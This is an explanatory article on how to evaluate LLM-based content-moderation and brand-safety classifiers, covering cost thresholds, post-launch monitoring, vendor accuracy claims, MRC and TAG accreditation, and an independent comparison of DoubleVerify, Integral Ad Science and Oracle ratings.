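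The published saving is larger, a fall in cost from $132 to $38, but the formula understates both costs because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. The figures imply that an error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents. At those prices, the reviews and remaining errors add up to about $219 for the simple rule and $123 for the trained model. Accepting every verdict without review would cost $127, so the best result in the study saves only about $4 compared with using no reviewers.

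The results on video were mixed. The trained model was no cheaper than the simple rule for Llama 3.2 11B or Qwen3-14B, even by the study's own formula. For GPT-4o-mini, people reviewed 80 videos to catch about 36 errors. By the same simple addition, the review cost more than leaving the errors alone.

The reason is the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, and few verdicts are that doubtful. But if an error costs ten times as much as a review, any verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong is worth checking. The method therefore looks much more useful for threats of violence than for alcohol ads, because errors about threats cost more.

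### Turning costs into thresholds

Hu's cost rule, which counts each miss as λ false alarms, can also help a team set thresholds. In the earlier comparison at 1% prevalence, gpt-4.1-mini was cheaper than Qwen2.5-32B when λ was 10, and Qwen was cheaper when λ was 100. The two cost the same when gpt-4.1-mini's extra misses, each counted λ times, balance Qwen's extra false alarms:

λ = (0.99 × (0.186 − 0.057)) / (0.01 × (0.249 − 0.087)) ≈ 79.

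A team therefore only has to decide whether a miss is more or less than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm, not agree on an exact λ. This cutoff depends heavily on prevalence, and would be about 7 if 10% of the content were harmful.

The same reasoning works for a single page. If the page has probability *q* of being unsafe, the expected loss is λ*q* from passing it and 1 − *q* from flagging it. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *q* is above 1/(1 + λ), which is about 9% for a λ of 10 and 1% for a λ of 100. The usual threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

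Human review adds a third price. Suppose λ is 10 and a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm:

| Chance that the page is unsafe | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.1 | Pass |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | Review |
| 60% | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Review |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Flag |

The best policy at these prices is to pass pages below 1%, flag those above 90% and send the rest to people. This assumes that reviewers are always right and that there are enough of them. At 30 seconds a page, one person can check about 960 pages in an eight-hour day. If 5,000 pages a day fall between the two thresholds, the team needs at least six reviewers or a narrower range.

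These decisions depend on *q* being a calibrated probability. If a team applied the table to raw, overconfident scores, it would automatically flag or pass many pages that a person should have reviewed. Each category also needs its own thresholds, since few companies would consider missing a beer advert as serious as missing a terrorist video.

### Filtering cheaply first

Many systems save money by using a language model only on the harder cases. Pereira (2026) reports in *SafeChat* that the delivery company DoorDash had found it costly to run everything through a language model. Its newer system, which handles millions of messages a day, uses fast in-house models for the obvious cases and a language model to score the rest on several scales. Staff don't need to program to write rules for acting on those scores, and they can test a new rule on past messages before it affects anyone.

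A cheap filter also changes the error rates. Suppose it clears 80,000 of the running example's 100,000 pages as obviously safe, including 50 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. The language model then classifies the remaining 20,000 pages, of which 950 are unsafe. If it still catches 90% of unsafe pages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, it flags 855 pages correctly and about 950 wrongly. Precision rises from 15% to 47%, and the cost of running the language model falls by four fifths.

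However, recall for the whole system drops to 85.5%. A test of the language model alone would still show 90%, so the team should run its test pages through the whole chain. The estimated gain in precision is also optimistic, because the filter has removed the safe pages that are easy to classify. If the false-alarm rate on the remaining pages were 10% instead of 5%, precision would be only 31%.

Besides the system that reviews one ad from each group of similar ads, Google Ads has used a language model to assess advertisers. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace and Dogra, 2024) describes a system that builds a profile from a company's ads, websites and targeting, then uses a language model to assess whether an advertiser with that profile is likely to break a given policy. This cut the share of wrongly flagged advertisers by 65% while recall stayed about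 the same. The model also draws on information about the brand from its training, which probably helps famous companies more than new ones. A team that copies the idea should check the false-alarm rate for small advertisers separately.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta is replacing human reviewers on a much larger scale. Language models had taken over half of its human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that shift to 2025, which would be before Meta announced its new systems in March 2026. The change covers ads as well as posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

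In early test results that Meta published in March, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. That reduction in mistakes is far larger than the 13% average Meta cited in November, though the two figures may come from different tests.

Meta's published rate of wrongful removals, under 0.1% of all content, also covers its older systems and human reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, an increase that a quarterly average would have mostly hidden.

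Meta also plans to use AI to measure the prevalence of violating content. This may well improve the measurement, but it makes trends harder to interpret, because a change in prevalence could come from the new method. Labelling the same sample with both methods for a few months would show how much of the change comes from the method. The model that measures violations may also miss the same posts as the model that removes them, so those posts would be neither removed nor counted as violations.

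Outside counts are a weak substitute. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. But the count depends partly on how many people know about the group, and it doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from correct ones.

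### What to monitor after launch

A classifier can get worse after launch because someone changed the model, prompt or threshold, or because the content changed, and no single check detects all of these changes.

**Random checks of passed content** are the only direct way to find misses, but they are slow. In the running example, 100 of the 94,150 passed pages are unsafe, so a weekly check of 500 random pages would find an unsafe one about every two weeks. If the miss rate doubled, the check would find about one a week, and the team could need months to be sure of the change. Checking 500 pages a week from the "near miss" group described earlier would reveal a change much sooner. That check would normally find about 11 unsafe pages a week, so a jump to 22 would stand out. The team still needs some fully random checks, because a new kind of harmful content may score near zero and never enter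 the near-miss group.

Appeals are good at revealing false alarms, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain. But nobody is notified when a harmful post is wrongly left up. Users can report such posts, but members of a closed group that shares hateful jokes are unlikely to. In advertising, even false alarms can go unnoticed, because a publisher may never learn that an advertiser skipped its page.

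The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, can differ widely from the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the others, there are 200 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. With perfect reviewers, the overturn rate is 31%, about three times the true 10% share of wrongful removals. If the platform then hides the appeal button and appeals in both groups halve, the number of successful appeals also halves, even though the classifier makes just as many mistakes. The team should therefore also check a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

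**Fixed items** are a set of labelled pages that never changes, used to check whether the classifier has changed. The team reruns the classifier on them after every edit to the model or policy, and on a schedule in case a supplier has changed something without saying so. Because the team sees the results repeatedly, these items can still help detect changes but no longer give a useful estimate of accuracy.

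The set also can't show how well the classifier handles new content. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust, in which a juice-box emoji stood for Jews. The classifier could still score well on a set collected before people began using that code, however many such posts it missed. The team needs to keep adding recent examples to a separate set, so that results on the original stay comparable over time.

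The team should decide before launch which results will make it act, because afterwards there is always a reason to wait another week. It could start with limits like these and adjust them once it knows how much each figure normally varies:

| Signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed items | More than twice as many flips as between identical runs, or any miss on a clear, severe case | Return to the old version |
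| Share of pages flagged | A change of a third within a day in any category or language | Read 100 of the affected pages, and roll back if the news doesn't explain the change |
| Successful appeals | Twice the usual number in a week | Check a random sample of removals, and roll back if precision has fallen |
| Unsafe pages in the near-miss sample | Twice the usual number | Lower the flagging threshold or roll back |

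Flags can rise suddenly even when the classifier is working correctly. After an earthquake, for example, a classifier that applies an airline's policy correctly will flag far more news pages than usual. This is why the first step after the second limit is crossed is to read pages.

To be able to roll back, the team also has to keep the old model, prompt, thresholds and fitted *T* together, since a *T* fitted for one model is wrong for another. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the team may fall back on a second model it has already tested, or on human reviewers. A new version can also run beside the old one for a few days without affecting moderation decisions, so that people can read the pages the two classify differently before it replaces the old one.

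### Reviewers who see the model's verdict

Escalation and appeals work only if reviewers judge each case independently. A reviewer who sees "unsafe, 97% confident" and a fluent explanation can agree with one click but needs a reason to disagree. Agreeing also feels safe if the model has been right on most of the last hundred items. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine automation bias, and tight time targets probably make it worse.

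When reviewers accept the model's wrong verdicts, they distort the monitoring as well as the decisions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 escalated verdicts are wrong and reviewers accept a third of those. The records then show 200 errors, so the model appears to be wrong 20% of the time instead of 30%. The other 100 errors are recorded as correct verdicts. If the team uses these reviews to train an escalation model like the one Bachar and colleagues built, that model learns to treat verdicts like these as reliable.

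The simplest remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. If that is too slow, the team can hide the answer on a random tenth of items and compare how often reviewers disagree with the model on those items and on the rest. If they disagree on 30% of the hidden items but only 20% of the others, they may be deferring to the model, or its explanations may be helping them notice things they would have missed. A senior reviewer can tell which by rereading some items from both groups without seeing the model's answer.

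### Outside scrutiny and legal reporting

So far, most of what outsiders know about Meta's new systems comes from Meta. The Oversight Board, a body of independent experts that makes binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms, is trying to change that. In March 2026, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the systems' possible benefits on the Board's behalf in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They also asked for regular audits based on actual performance and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

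The inquiry itself began in October, with the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. It has had early access to Meta's system, but on confidential terms, so its report may not contain the error rates that an outsider would want. The report will offer guidance to the whole industry, and the Board has yet to announce any findings. (The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) is a separate study of how willing chatbots are to criticise governments, and it doesn't test moderation.)

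Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" at least once a year, though small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. That breakdown could reveal weaknesses outside English like those Meta's employees described. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

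The law doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall, but a platform could report the share of automated removals that it reversed on appeal. That figure would leave out all the violating content the system missed and every wrongful removal that nobody appealed, and it would look better if appealing became harder. Two platforms' figures are therefore comparable only if both explain what they counted. The reporting duty applies to platforms and other online intermediaries, so it probably doesn't cover a vendor that rates pages for advertisers.

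## Reading vendors' accuracy claims and audit certificates

Advertisers rarely see how often a vendor's classifier misses unsafe content or flags safe content. Most of what they know about it comes from sales pages, earnings calls and audit certificates. Many of the figures in these sources are accurate, but few measure either kind of error.

### "99% safe"

Many claims are about the share of ad placements that appeared beside acceptable content. Google, for instance, has described YouTube as "99% brand safe".

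A rate like this depends heavily on which content the advertiser bought. In the running example, 99.9% of the pages the classifier passes are safe. A seed company that used no classifier and advertised on gardening sites, where perhaps one page in 1,000 is unsafe, could report the same figure. To show that its classifier helped, the vendor would need to report the rate on the same content without filtering.

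If a vendor uses its own classifier to judge which placements were safe, a worse classifier can make the vendor's results look better because it misses more violations. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 ads ran beside unsuitable content. Ignoring false alarms, the vendor would report a violation rate of 4.5% if its classifier caught 90% of those placements, but only 2.25% if it caught 45%.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Integral Ad Science's *Media Quality Report* (2026) says that brand safety and suitability improved worldwide in 2025, though results varied by region, industry and type of content. According to an earlier figure, North America's violation rate was 4.6% in 2024, down 15% from the year before. PPC Land notes that the content may have become safer or the measurement may have changed. A vendor could find out which by having people label a random sample of placements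 from both years.

Google's figure for YouTube has a much better basis, because people check the placements and the company explains its method. As of April 2024, Google calculated

advertiser safety error rate = ad impressions on unsafe content / all ad impressions.

Google drew 1,000 ad impressions at random each day, five days a week, and trained reviewers judged the video behind each one. "Unsafe" meant anything that GARM's brand-safety floor excludes. Google then averaged 60 days of results, or 60,000 impressions, and reported an unsafe rate below 1%, with a margin of error of 5 to 10% of that rate. In a simple random sample of that size, a rate below about 0.6% would have a margin above 10%, so the rate was probably between 0.6% and 1%. At 0.7%, an advertiser that bought 100 million impressions could expect about 700,000 to appear beside unsafe content.

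A 60-day average can hide a bad day. If the rate is normally 0.7% and jumps to 10% for one day, the average rises only to about 0.86%, and Google promises to notify advertisers only when it exceeds 1%. The sample also leaves out videos that have since been deleted or made private. Google considers the effect insignificant, but unsafe videos seem more likely than safe ones to become unavailable. If a quarter of them did so before review and hardly any safe ones did, a true rate of 0.7% would be measured as about 0.5%.

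The reviewers' decisions also help train Google's classifiers. If reviewers misread a rule, the classifiers can learn the same mistake, and the error rate won't include it.

Even a perfectly measured error rate would not count the harmless videos that lost their advertising, so YouTube could bring the rate close to zero by showing ads only on a few hand-checked channels. The rate also wouldn't help an airline that wants to avoid breaking news about wars, because GARM's floor permits most of that coverage.

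### "42% more accurate"

On its page *Keep Your Ads Away From Unsuitable Environments*, Integral Ad Science claims to be "42% more accurate than the next best provider at classifying online content". The company doesn't name the other provider, describe the test or define accuracy on that page.

The figure comes from a 2019 test of another company's software. The Ozone Project, an advertising business owned by four British news publishers, was choosing a supplier to classify its publishers' articles. ExchangeWire's *The Ozone Project Selects ADmantX to Power the Contextual Classification* (2019) reports that Ozone had people score each supplier's work on a large sample of articles and found ADmantX 42% more accurate than the runner-up. Three months later, Integral Ad Science (2019) announced that it was buying ADmantX. By August 2020, Integral Ad Science was citing an "independent evaluation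 conducted by Ozone" as proof of its own technology's accuracy in *IAS introduces 'Context Control'* (2020), and it was still using the 42% figure in 2026.

Ozone's test had some strengths. Ozone ran it as a customer before choosing a supplier, people did the scoring, and the articles were the kind Ozone needed to classify. But the test measured contextual classification, such as recognising that an article is about football or finance. A classifier can do that well and still confuse a drink-driving report with a recovery story. The version tested is also seven years old, and Integral Ad Science has presumably changed the software since.

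The number is also ambiguous:

| Possible meaning of "42% more accurate" | Runner-up's accuracy | Winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 42% more correct answers | 30% | 43% |
| 42% more correct answers | 65% | 92% |
| 42 percentage points higher | 50% | 92% |
| 42% fewer errors | 90% | 94% |

In the first row, the winner gets more than half of its answers wrong. If the claim means 42% more correct answers, the runner-up can't have been more than about 70% accurate, since the winner can't exceed 100%. When only 1% of pages are unsafe, a program that passes everything is 99% accurate, so no program could be 42% more accurate than that. A gap that large is more plausible in a task like choosing among many topics, and it doesn't show how well the software finds rare unsafe pages.

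Integral Ad Science made a bigger claim in its May 2024 earnings call, that its technology had delivered "up to 74% more accurate brand suitability measurement" on social media than other providers' products, according to the transcript *IAS exceeds Q1 expectations, raises full-year outlook*. The company credited the figure to "a recent IAS study" but doesn't seem to have published the method. If 74% means more correct answers, the competitor in that comparison was right at most 57% of the time. Given the words "up to", the gap could also have been 74% on one platform and close to zero on the others.

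Integral Ad Science advertises coverage of more than 99% of the world's commercial internet traffic and more than 40 languages. This may mean it can rate pages almost anywhere, but a buyer also needs to know how often those ratings are right. A vendor could cover Tamil and still miss half of the unsafe pages in that language.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can learn a lot from seven questions, some of which overlap with the list advertisers can find in the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026).

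1. Whose policy did the test use? The vendor should provide the written definition of each category, including exceptions. A good result on GARM's floor doesn't show that the classifier can apply the car maker's exception for recovery stories.
2. Whose labels counted as correct? Ideally, at least two people labelled each item without seeing the classifier's verdict, and the vendor can report how often they agreed.
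3. How did the vendor choose the sample, and what share of it was unsafe? Without that share, nobody can convert the vendor's precision into the precision the buyer will get.
4. What were the miss rate and false-alarm rate in each category and language? The vendor should also give the number of items behind each rate, because a miss rate based on 20 unsafe pages is little better than an anecdote.
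5. Which version of the model did it test, and what has changed since? The council also suggests asking how often the vendor retrains or replaces its model, and whether customers hear about the effect on their figures.
6. What share of content did the classifier never score? Google explains that when Integral Ad Science can't rate an impression, nobody can describe it as safe or unsafe. Suppose a vendor leaves 10,000 of 100,000 impressions unrated and finds 99% of the rest safe. It can advertise a rate of 99%, but it has found only 89.1% of all the impressions safe.
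7. Who paid for the test, who ran it, and would they have published a bad result? If a vendor commissions ten comparisons and advertises the best one, even an honest test can mislead.

The answers for the three best-known claims look like this:

| | "42% more accurate" | "Up to 74% more accurate" | YouTube "99% brand safe" (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Contextual categories, not listed | Brand suitability, not defined | GARM's floor |
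| Labels | Human reviewers | Not stated | Reviewers trained for Google |
| Sample | "Large", from publishers | Social media, size not stated | 60,000 random ad impressions |
| Share unsafe | Not stated | Not stated | Below 1%, after filtering |
| Miss and false-alarm rates | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version | ADmantX's software in 2019 | Not stated | Models updated daily |
| Not scored | Not stated | Not stated | Deleted and private videos |
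| Who ran it | Ozone, a customer | Integral Ad Science | Google |

None of the three includes a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Vendors may have good reasons to keep some details private, since a spammer could use them to avoid detection. A buyer can still have its own staff label several hundred pages, send them to the vendor without the labels, and count the errors. The set should contain plenty of unsafe pages, because a random sample of that size would contain almost none.

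### What the Media Rating Council audits

A vendor can also cite accreditation by the Media Rating Council, the US body that audits advertising measurement. The audits are voluntary. An independent accounting firm examines the service, and the council's board decides whether to accredit it.

The council has two sets of rules for rating content. The first, from 2012, covers services that classify whole sites using keywords and other text, and doesn't contain the word "safety" (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, 2025, *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*). The second, a 2018 supplement, covers content-level services, which have to examine images, video and audio as well as text. Few companies have built such a service and submitted it for an audit, and even fewer have gained accreditation.

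The 2018 requirements resemble a good validation process. A vendor must test its models on data it didn't train them on and update them as content changes. It must send known weak spots to human reviewers, whose findings go back into the models at least several times a year, according to PPC Land. The reviewers need training, supervision and regular assessment. For mobile apps, the vendor can't rely only on the app store description. The vendor must also tell customers how much the service depends on machine learning and where a shortage of data makes it less accurate.

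Most of the Media Rating Council's accreditation requirements concern how the vendor works, and none in the council's summary sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. Accreditation is therefore good evidence that a vendor follows proper procedures, but it doesn't mean that the vendor's classifier is accurate. It gives a buyer more reason to ask for error figures, because the council's general standards require vendors to disclose error rates or confidence intervals for their models' results.

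For years, vendors could make accreditation for a property-level service sound much stronger than it was. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* quotes DoubleVerify's website as advertising accreditation for "property-level brand safety and suitability". An advertiser could easily have thought this meant someone had audited how well DoubleVerify checks individual pages and their images.

The council's October 2025 policy bars that wording. A vendor may use "brand safety" only for a service that has content-level accreditation, and only where the vendor can analyse the content itself. For example, a vendor that can analyse content on YouTube can't use the term for a text-only service on news sites. Ivie and colleagues gave vendors six months to change their product names, metrics and marketing. Since 18 April 2026, the council's policy has been to stop accrediting any vendor that still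 sells a property-level service as brand safety.

Property-level vendors must also disclose several limitations, including:

- that they don't examine images, video or audio, and so provide no assurance of content-level brand safety
- when an unclassified page takes on the rating of its whole site
- how often they revisit pages and how long they keep old ratings
- how much error comes from sampling and from other causes
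- whether they rate apps using app-store details

These disclosures answer part of the question about unscored content. If the earthquake article has inherited its news site's low-risk rating, for example, the airline could learn this only from the disclosure. A vendor that does analyse individual pages may also report its results by site, as long as it explains this.

The policy still allows "suitability" as a label for property-level services that make the required disclosures. This is odd, because judging suitability often takes a closer reading of the page than judging safety does. For example, telling a breaking news report from a feature about the same battle is harder than recognising terrorist propaganda. The policy also lets a vendor comply by renaming a "brand safety" product "brand suitability" without improving it, so buyers should ask whether the software changed along with the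 name.

### How narrow a certificate can be

Zefr, the vendor behind the 1,500-video study, gained content-level accreditation in March 2026. TechIntelPro's *Zefr Earns MRC Accreditation for YouTube Content-Level Brand Safety* (2026) describes it as the first for an outside company's service integrated with YouTube. The accreditation covers safety and suitability labels for English-language in-stream video on computers, phones and connected TVs. It does not cover Google's other properties, other companies' platforms or the reporting of volumes.

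Zefr also sells its services on TikTok, Snap and Meta's platforms. An advertiser that runs ads alongside Spanish-language videos on TikTok gets no direct assurance from this certificate, although Zefr may use much of the same technology there.

YouTube's accreditation for its own brand-safety process has had similar gaps. MediaPost's *YouTube Earns MRC Brand-Safety Accreditation For Shorts* (2026) reports that the council renewed it in June for a sixth consecutive year and extended it to Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Advertisers on Shorts couldn't rely on it during the previous five years. According to Google, the accreditation in 2024 also excluded live streams, YouTube Kids, YouTube Music, connected TVs and the tools that advertisers use to set their own suitability limits. Some of those exclusions may have changed since.

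The Media Rating Council has admitted that its public list of accredited services should be clearer. In Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, the council explains that Google's brand-safety accreditation covers only parts of YouTube. Each accredited company receives a formal letter stating the scope of its audit, which the company is free to share. Buyers should ask for this letter and check whether it covers the platforms, languages, ad formats and devices in their planned campaign.

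Accreditation can also end quickly. The council accredited the Facebook and Instagram feeds for content-level brand safety in June 2025 and renewed its accreditation of Facebook's in-stream video. EMARKETER's *Meta withdraws from Media Rating Council brand safety audits* reports that Meta withdrew from the annual brand-safety audits around October and lost all three accreditations. Meta kept its accreditations for measurements such as whether people could see an ad and whether fake traffic had inflated the figures. A presentation could correctly call Meta "accredited" and still mislead someone asking about brand safety.

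Meta said that advertisers value checks by outside companies, and it asked the council to prioritise auditing those instead. That is a reasonable preference, and the withdrawal isn't evidence that Meta's classifiers got worse. But Meta gave up the audit of its own process shortly before announcing that it would move much of its content and ad review to language models. An audit of an outside vendor could show how well that vendor labels posts on Facebook, but not how Meta's own models make their decisions.

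### Rules for AI-based measurement

The council is writing standards for AI, and in July 2026 it published interim guidance on how its existing rules apply. The guidance has nine principles: explainability, compliance, fairness, transparency, security, data protection, reliability, accountability and adaptability. Reliability means a model can produce valid and accurate results for its stated purpose. Accountability means the vendor knows the model's inputs, thresholds, assumptions and limits, and quantifies them where possible.

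The principles are broad, but the Media Rating Council links them to specific rules in seven existing standards. For example, vendors should try out and validate a new model before using it, and should disclose how much a major change in method affects their figures. If a vendor's violation rate falls after it switches models, a customer can cite the disclosure rule to ask how much of the fall came from the switch.

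Some of the rules are awkward to apply to general-purpose models. A vendor that trained its own classifier knows what was in the training data and can keep the test set separate, but one that uses a model from OpenAI or Google usually can't know whether the model saw the test items in training. The council says its new standards will address risks including dependence on AI suppliers, bias in training data and variation in models' performance.

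The new standards, which will cover brand safety among other uses, are running late. In July the council expected to complete them in phases during 2026 and early 2027. In November it announced that a first draft would open for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second would follow by the middle of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). Until the final versions arrive, auditors will judge language models mainly by rules that the council wrote for earlier technology, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an accredited vendor has passed tests of prompt wording or model updates like those described earlier.

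### Certification by the Trustworthy Accountability Group

The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an advertising trade body, awards the "Brand Safety Certified" badge to ad buyers, sellers and intermediaries as well as vendors. Its scheme aims to reduce the risk that ads appear in the wrong places, whereas the Media Rating Council audits how a service measures and reports those placements.

Certified companies must use a recognised list of harmful content categories. Under the guidelines that Adalytics quotes, this can be either GARM's 12 floor categories or a list of 11 from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body. Only GARM's list includes misinformation, so two certified companies may follow different policies on it.

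The guidelines also forbid ads beside any content in the floor categories, a rule that no classifier could meet at scale if it were taken literally. The badge is better evidence that a company has accepted the rules than that its software rarely makes mistakes. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify both held it when Adalytics found ads containing their code on pages that several advertisers considered unsafe, although the code may sometimes have served another purpose, such as detecting fraud.

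### When a regulator asks for the evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise accuracy they can't support. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, and that Workado had marketed it for many kinds of writing even though its model could classify only academic text effectively.

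The settlement bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order applies only to Workado, whose text detector is a different product from a brand-safety classifier. But a test on one kind of content can mislead buyers who use the product on another, and Ozone's test of British news articles could mislead an advertiser buying video in the same way. An advertiser can put a similar duty in its contract by requiring the vendor to keep the test data behind any accuracy figure and to repeat the test on the advertiser's own content after each major model change.

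## What independent tests of brand-safety services found

Vendors keep their models secret, but outsiders can sometimes see how a service rated real pages or which ads ran on them. The evidence so far comes mainly from one academic comparison of three services and from investigations by Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data. Both test finished products, which combine AI models with hand-written rules, stored ratings and each customer's settings, so a bad result doesn't show that GPT or Gemini would make the same mistake on that page.

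### Three services, one article

In most ad auctions, a page's safety rating passes between companies' servers, where readers can't see it. Some publishers also load the rating through Google's ad-serving code, which runs in the reader's browser. Smith and colleagues used these visible ratings to compare DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle.

The researchers checked the 250 most popular sites on a list of more than 5,000 news domains and found brand-safety ratings in the code of 55. They added four sites from a publisher that cooperated anonymously, then dropped sites that were not in English or always redirected to a subscription page, which left 51. For most of these, they collected the first 100 articles that Google News returned. A program visited each article and saved the rating codes, which a company that buys ads helped them decode. They ended up with 3,219 articles rated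 by at least one service.

At least one service rated 1,416 of those articles (44%) unsafe. The share was 52% on general and breaking news sites and 33% on sites about a single subject, such as business. Each advertiser chooses which categories and risk levels to avoid, so the share of articles that lost their advertising may differ from 44%.

| | Oracle | Integral Ad Science | DoubleVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
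| Categories | 10 | 29 | 17 |
| Articles rated | 1,053 | 1,666 | 1,261 |
| Rated unsafe | 234 (22%) | 895 (54%) | 448 (about 35%) |

These percentages can't show which service is strictest, because the services mostly rated different sites. Only Integral Ad Science rated the Daily Mail, for example, and it flagged every article there. A fairer comparison uses the 672 articles that more than one service rated. Of these, 583 were rated by two services, which disagreed on 23%. All three rated the other 89, and at least one service disagreed with the others on 41.6%.

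| | Articles | Disagreed | Alpha | Lowest possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify and Oracle | 249 | 14.1% | 0.53 | 7.0% |
| Integral Ad Science and Oracle | 329 | 29.8% | 0.42 | 14.9% |
| Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.2% | 0.19 | 18.6% |
| All three | 89 | 41.6% | 0.35 | 13.9% |

Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is below the usual minimum of 0.667 in every row. Part of the increase from 23% to 41.6% is arithmetic. When three yes/no verdicts aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair disagreed on about 28% of the 89 articles. All 89 came from forbes.com, so they are weak evidence about other sites.

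### What the disagreement proves

If two services give opposite verdicts on an article, one of them must be wrong by any single standard. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of articles on which they disagree. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.2% of the articles tested, so their average error rate is at least 18.6%. It could be higher, since they may also agree on a wrong answer. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each group, but doesn't show which service made the errors.

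The services don't claim to share a standard, though. Integral Ad Science has categories for politics and pop culture, DoubleVerify has one for celebrity gossip, and Oracle had none of these. One service can therefore flag an article about an election while another passes it, and both can be correct under their own rules. Integral Ad Science usually doesn't give an article an overall rating, so Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if the company had flagged it in any category. Of the 895 articles counted as unsafe, 186 had the politics flag, which an advertiser with no objection to politics would ignore.

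To deal with this, the researchers also compared only categories that clearly matched, such as crime, and treated any level of risk as a flag. In 369 comparisons at least one service had flagged the article, and in 231 of them (63%) the services disagreed. (A few Forbes articles count more than once, because they appear in both the two-way and the three-way comparisons.)

The 63% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is because it leaves out every article that no service flagged. The two human reviewers in the earlier example, whose alpha was a mediocre 0.58, disagreed on 40 of the 70 pages that either of them flagged, or 57%. Across the matching categories, the average alpha was 0.63 for DoubleVerify and Oracle, 0.44 for Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, and 0.37 for Integral Ad Science and Oracle. The best pair of services therefore agreed slightly more than the human reviewers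 did, and the other two pairs agreed clearly less.

Integral Ad Science's high overall flag rate probably comes mostly from having more categories to flag. In the categories it shared with Oracle, Oracle alone raised a flag 75 times and Integral Ad Science alone 66 times, and 39 of those 66 flags were only low risk.

Agreement varied by subject. Integral Ad Science and Oracle disagreed on 27 of the 31 articles that either flagged for hate speech, while DoubleVerify and Oracle disagreed on only 5 of 12 for terrorism. With counts this small, a few articles would change the ranking, but the companies do seem to define hate speech differently.

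### Articles that settle the question

Some ratings are clearly wrong to anyone who reads the article. Integral Ad Science rated an article about an update to Samsung's Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs, but Smith and colleagues read it and found no reason for the rating. Oracle did not flag the article, and neither did Integral Ad Science's separate category for illegal and recreational drugs.

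The other two services made mistakes as well. DoubleVerify didn't flag for death and injury an article reporting that the explosions of Hezbollah members' pagers had killed nine people and injured 2,750. Oracle flagged a New Yorker article about Black identity as crime. The swap test for group names would reveal this kind of error, though one article isn't enough to prove a bias.

Integral Ad Science's ratings were also often inconsistent. It has separate "Adult" and "Sexual Content" categories, and in 155 of the 179 articles it flagged for at least one, it passed the other. Smith and colleagues count 12 articles about rape, sexual assault or trafficking among the extreme cases. Those cases may partly reflect how the categories are defined, because a report on a rape trial isn't erotic and might belong under crime. The company's rating of an article about plans for an Arizona highway as medium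 risk for adult content is harder to excuse.

These findings don't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, because nobody labelled the 3,219 articles by hand. The sample also includes only publishers that chose to load the ratings. The ratings are old, too. The pager explosions happened in September 2024, and DoubleVerify has since linked its AI tools through what it calls a "cognitive engine", according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Makes Brand Safety Agentic, Deploys 'Cognitive Engine'* (2026).

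One of the researchers works for DeepSee.io, which studies the quality of publishers' sites and whose chief executive has called for measurement firms to publish more detailed accuracy data, according to Digiday. The company therefore has an interest in the subject, but the data are public, so readers can check the Samsung example themselves.

Earlier studies of similar tools covered social media instead of news. Smith and colleagues describe a study of software that matches advertisers with influencers. The software calculated a "family friendly" score from a keyword list containing "gay" and "queer", so it systematically gave LGBTQ creators lower scores.

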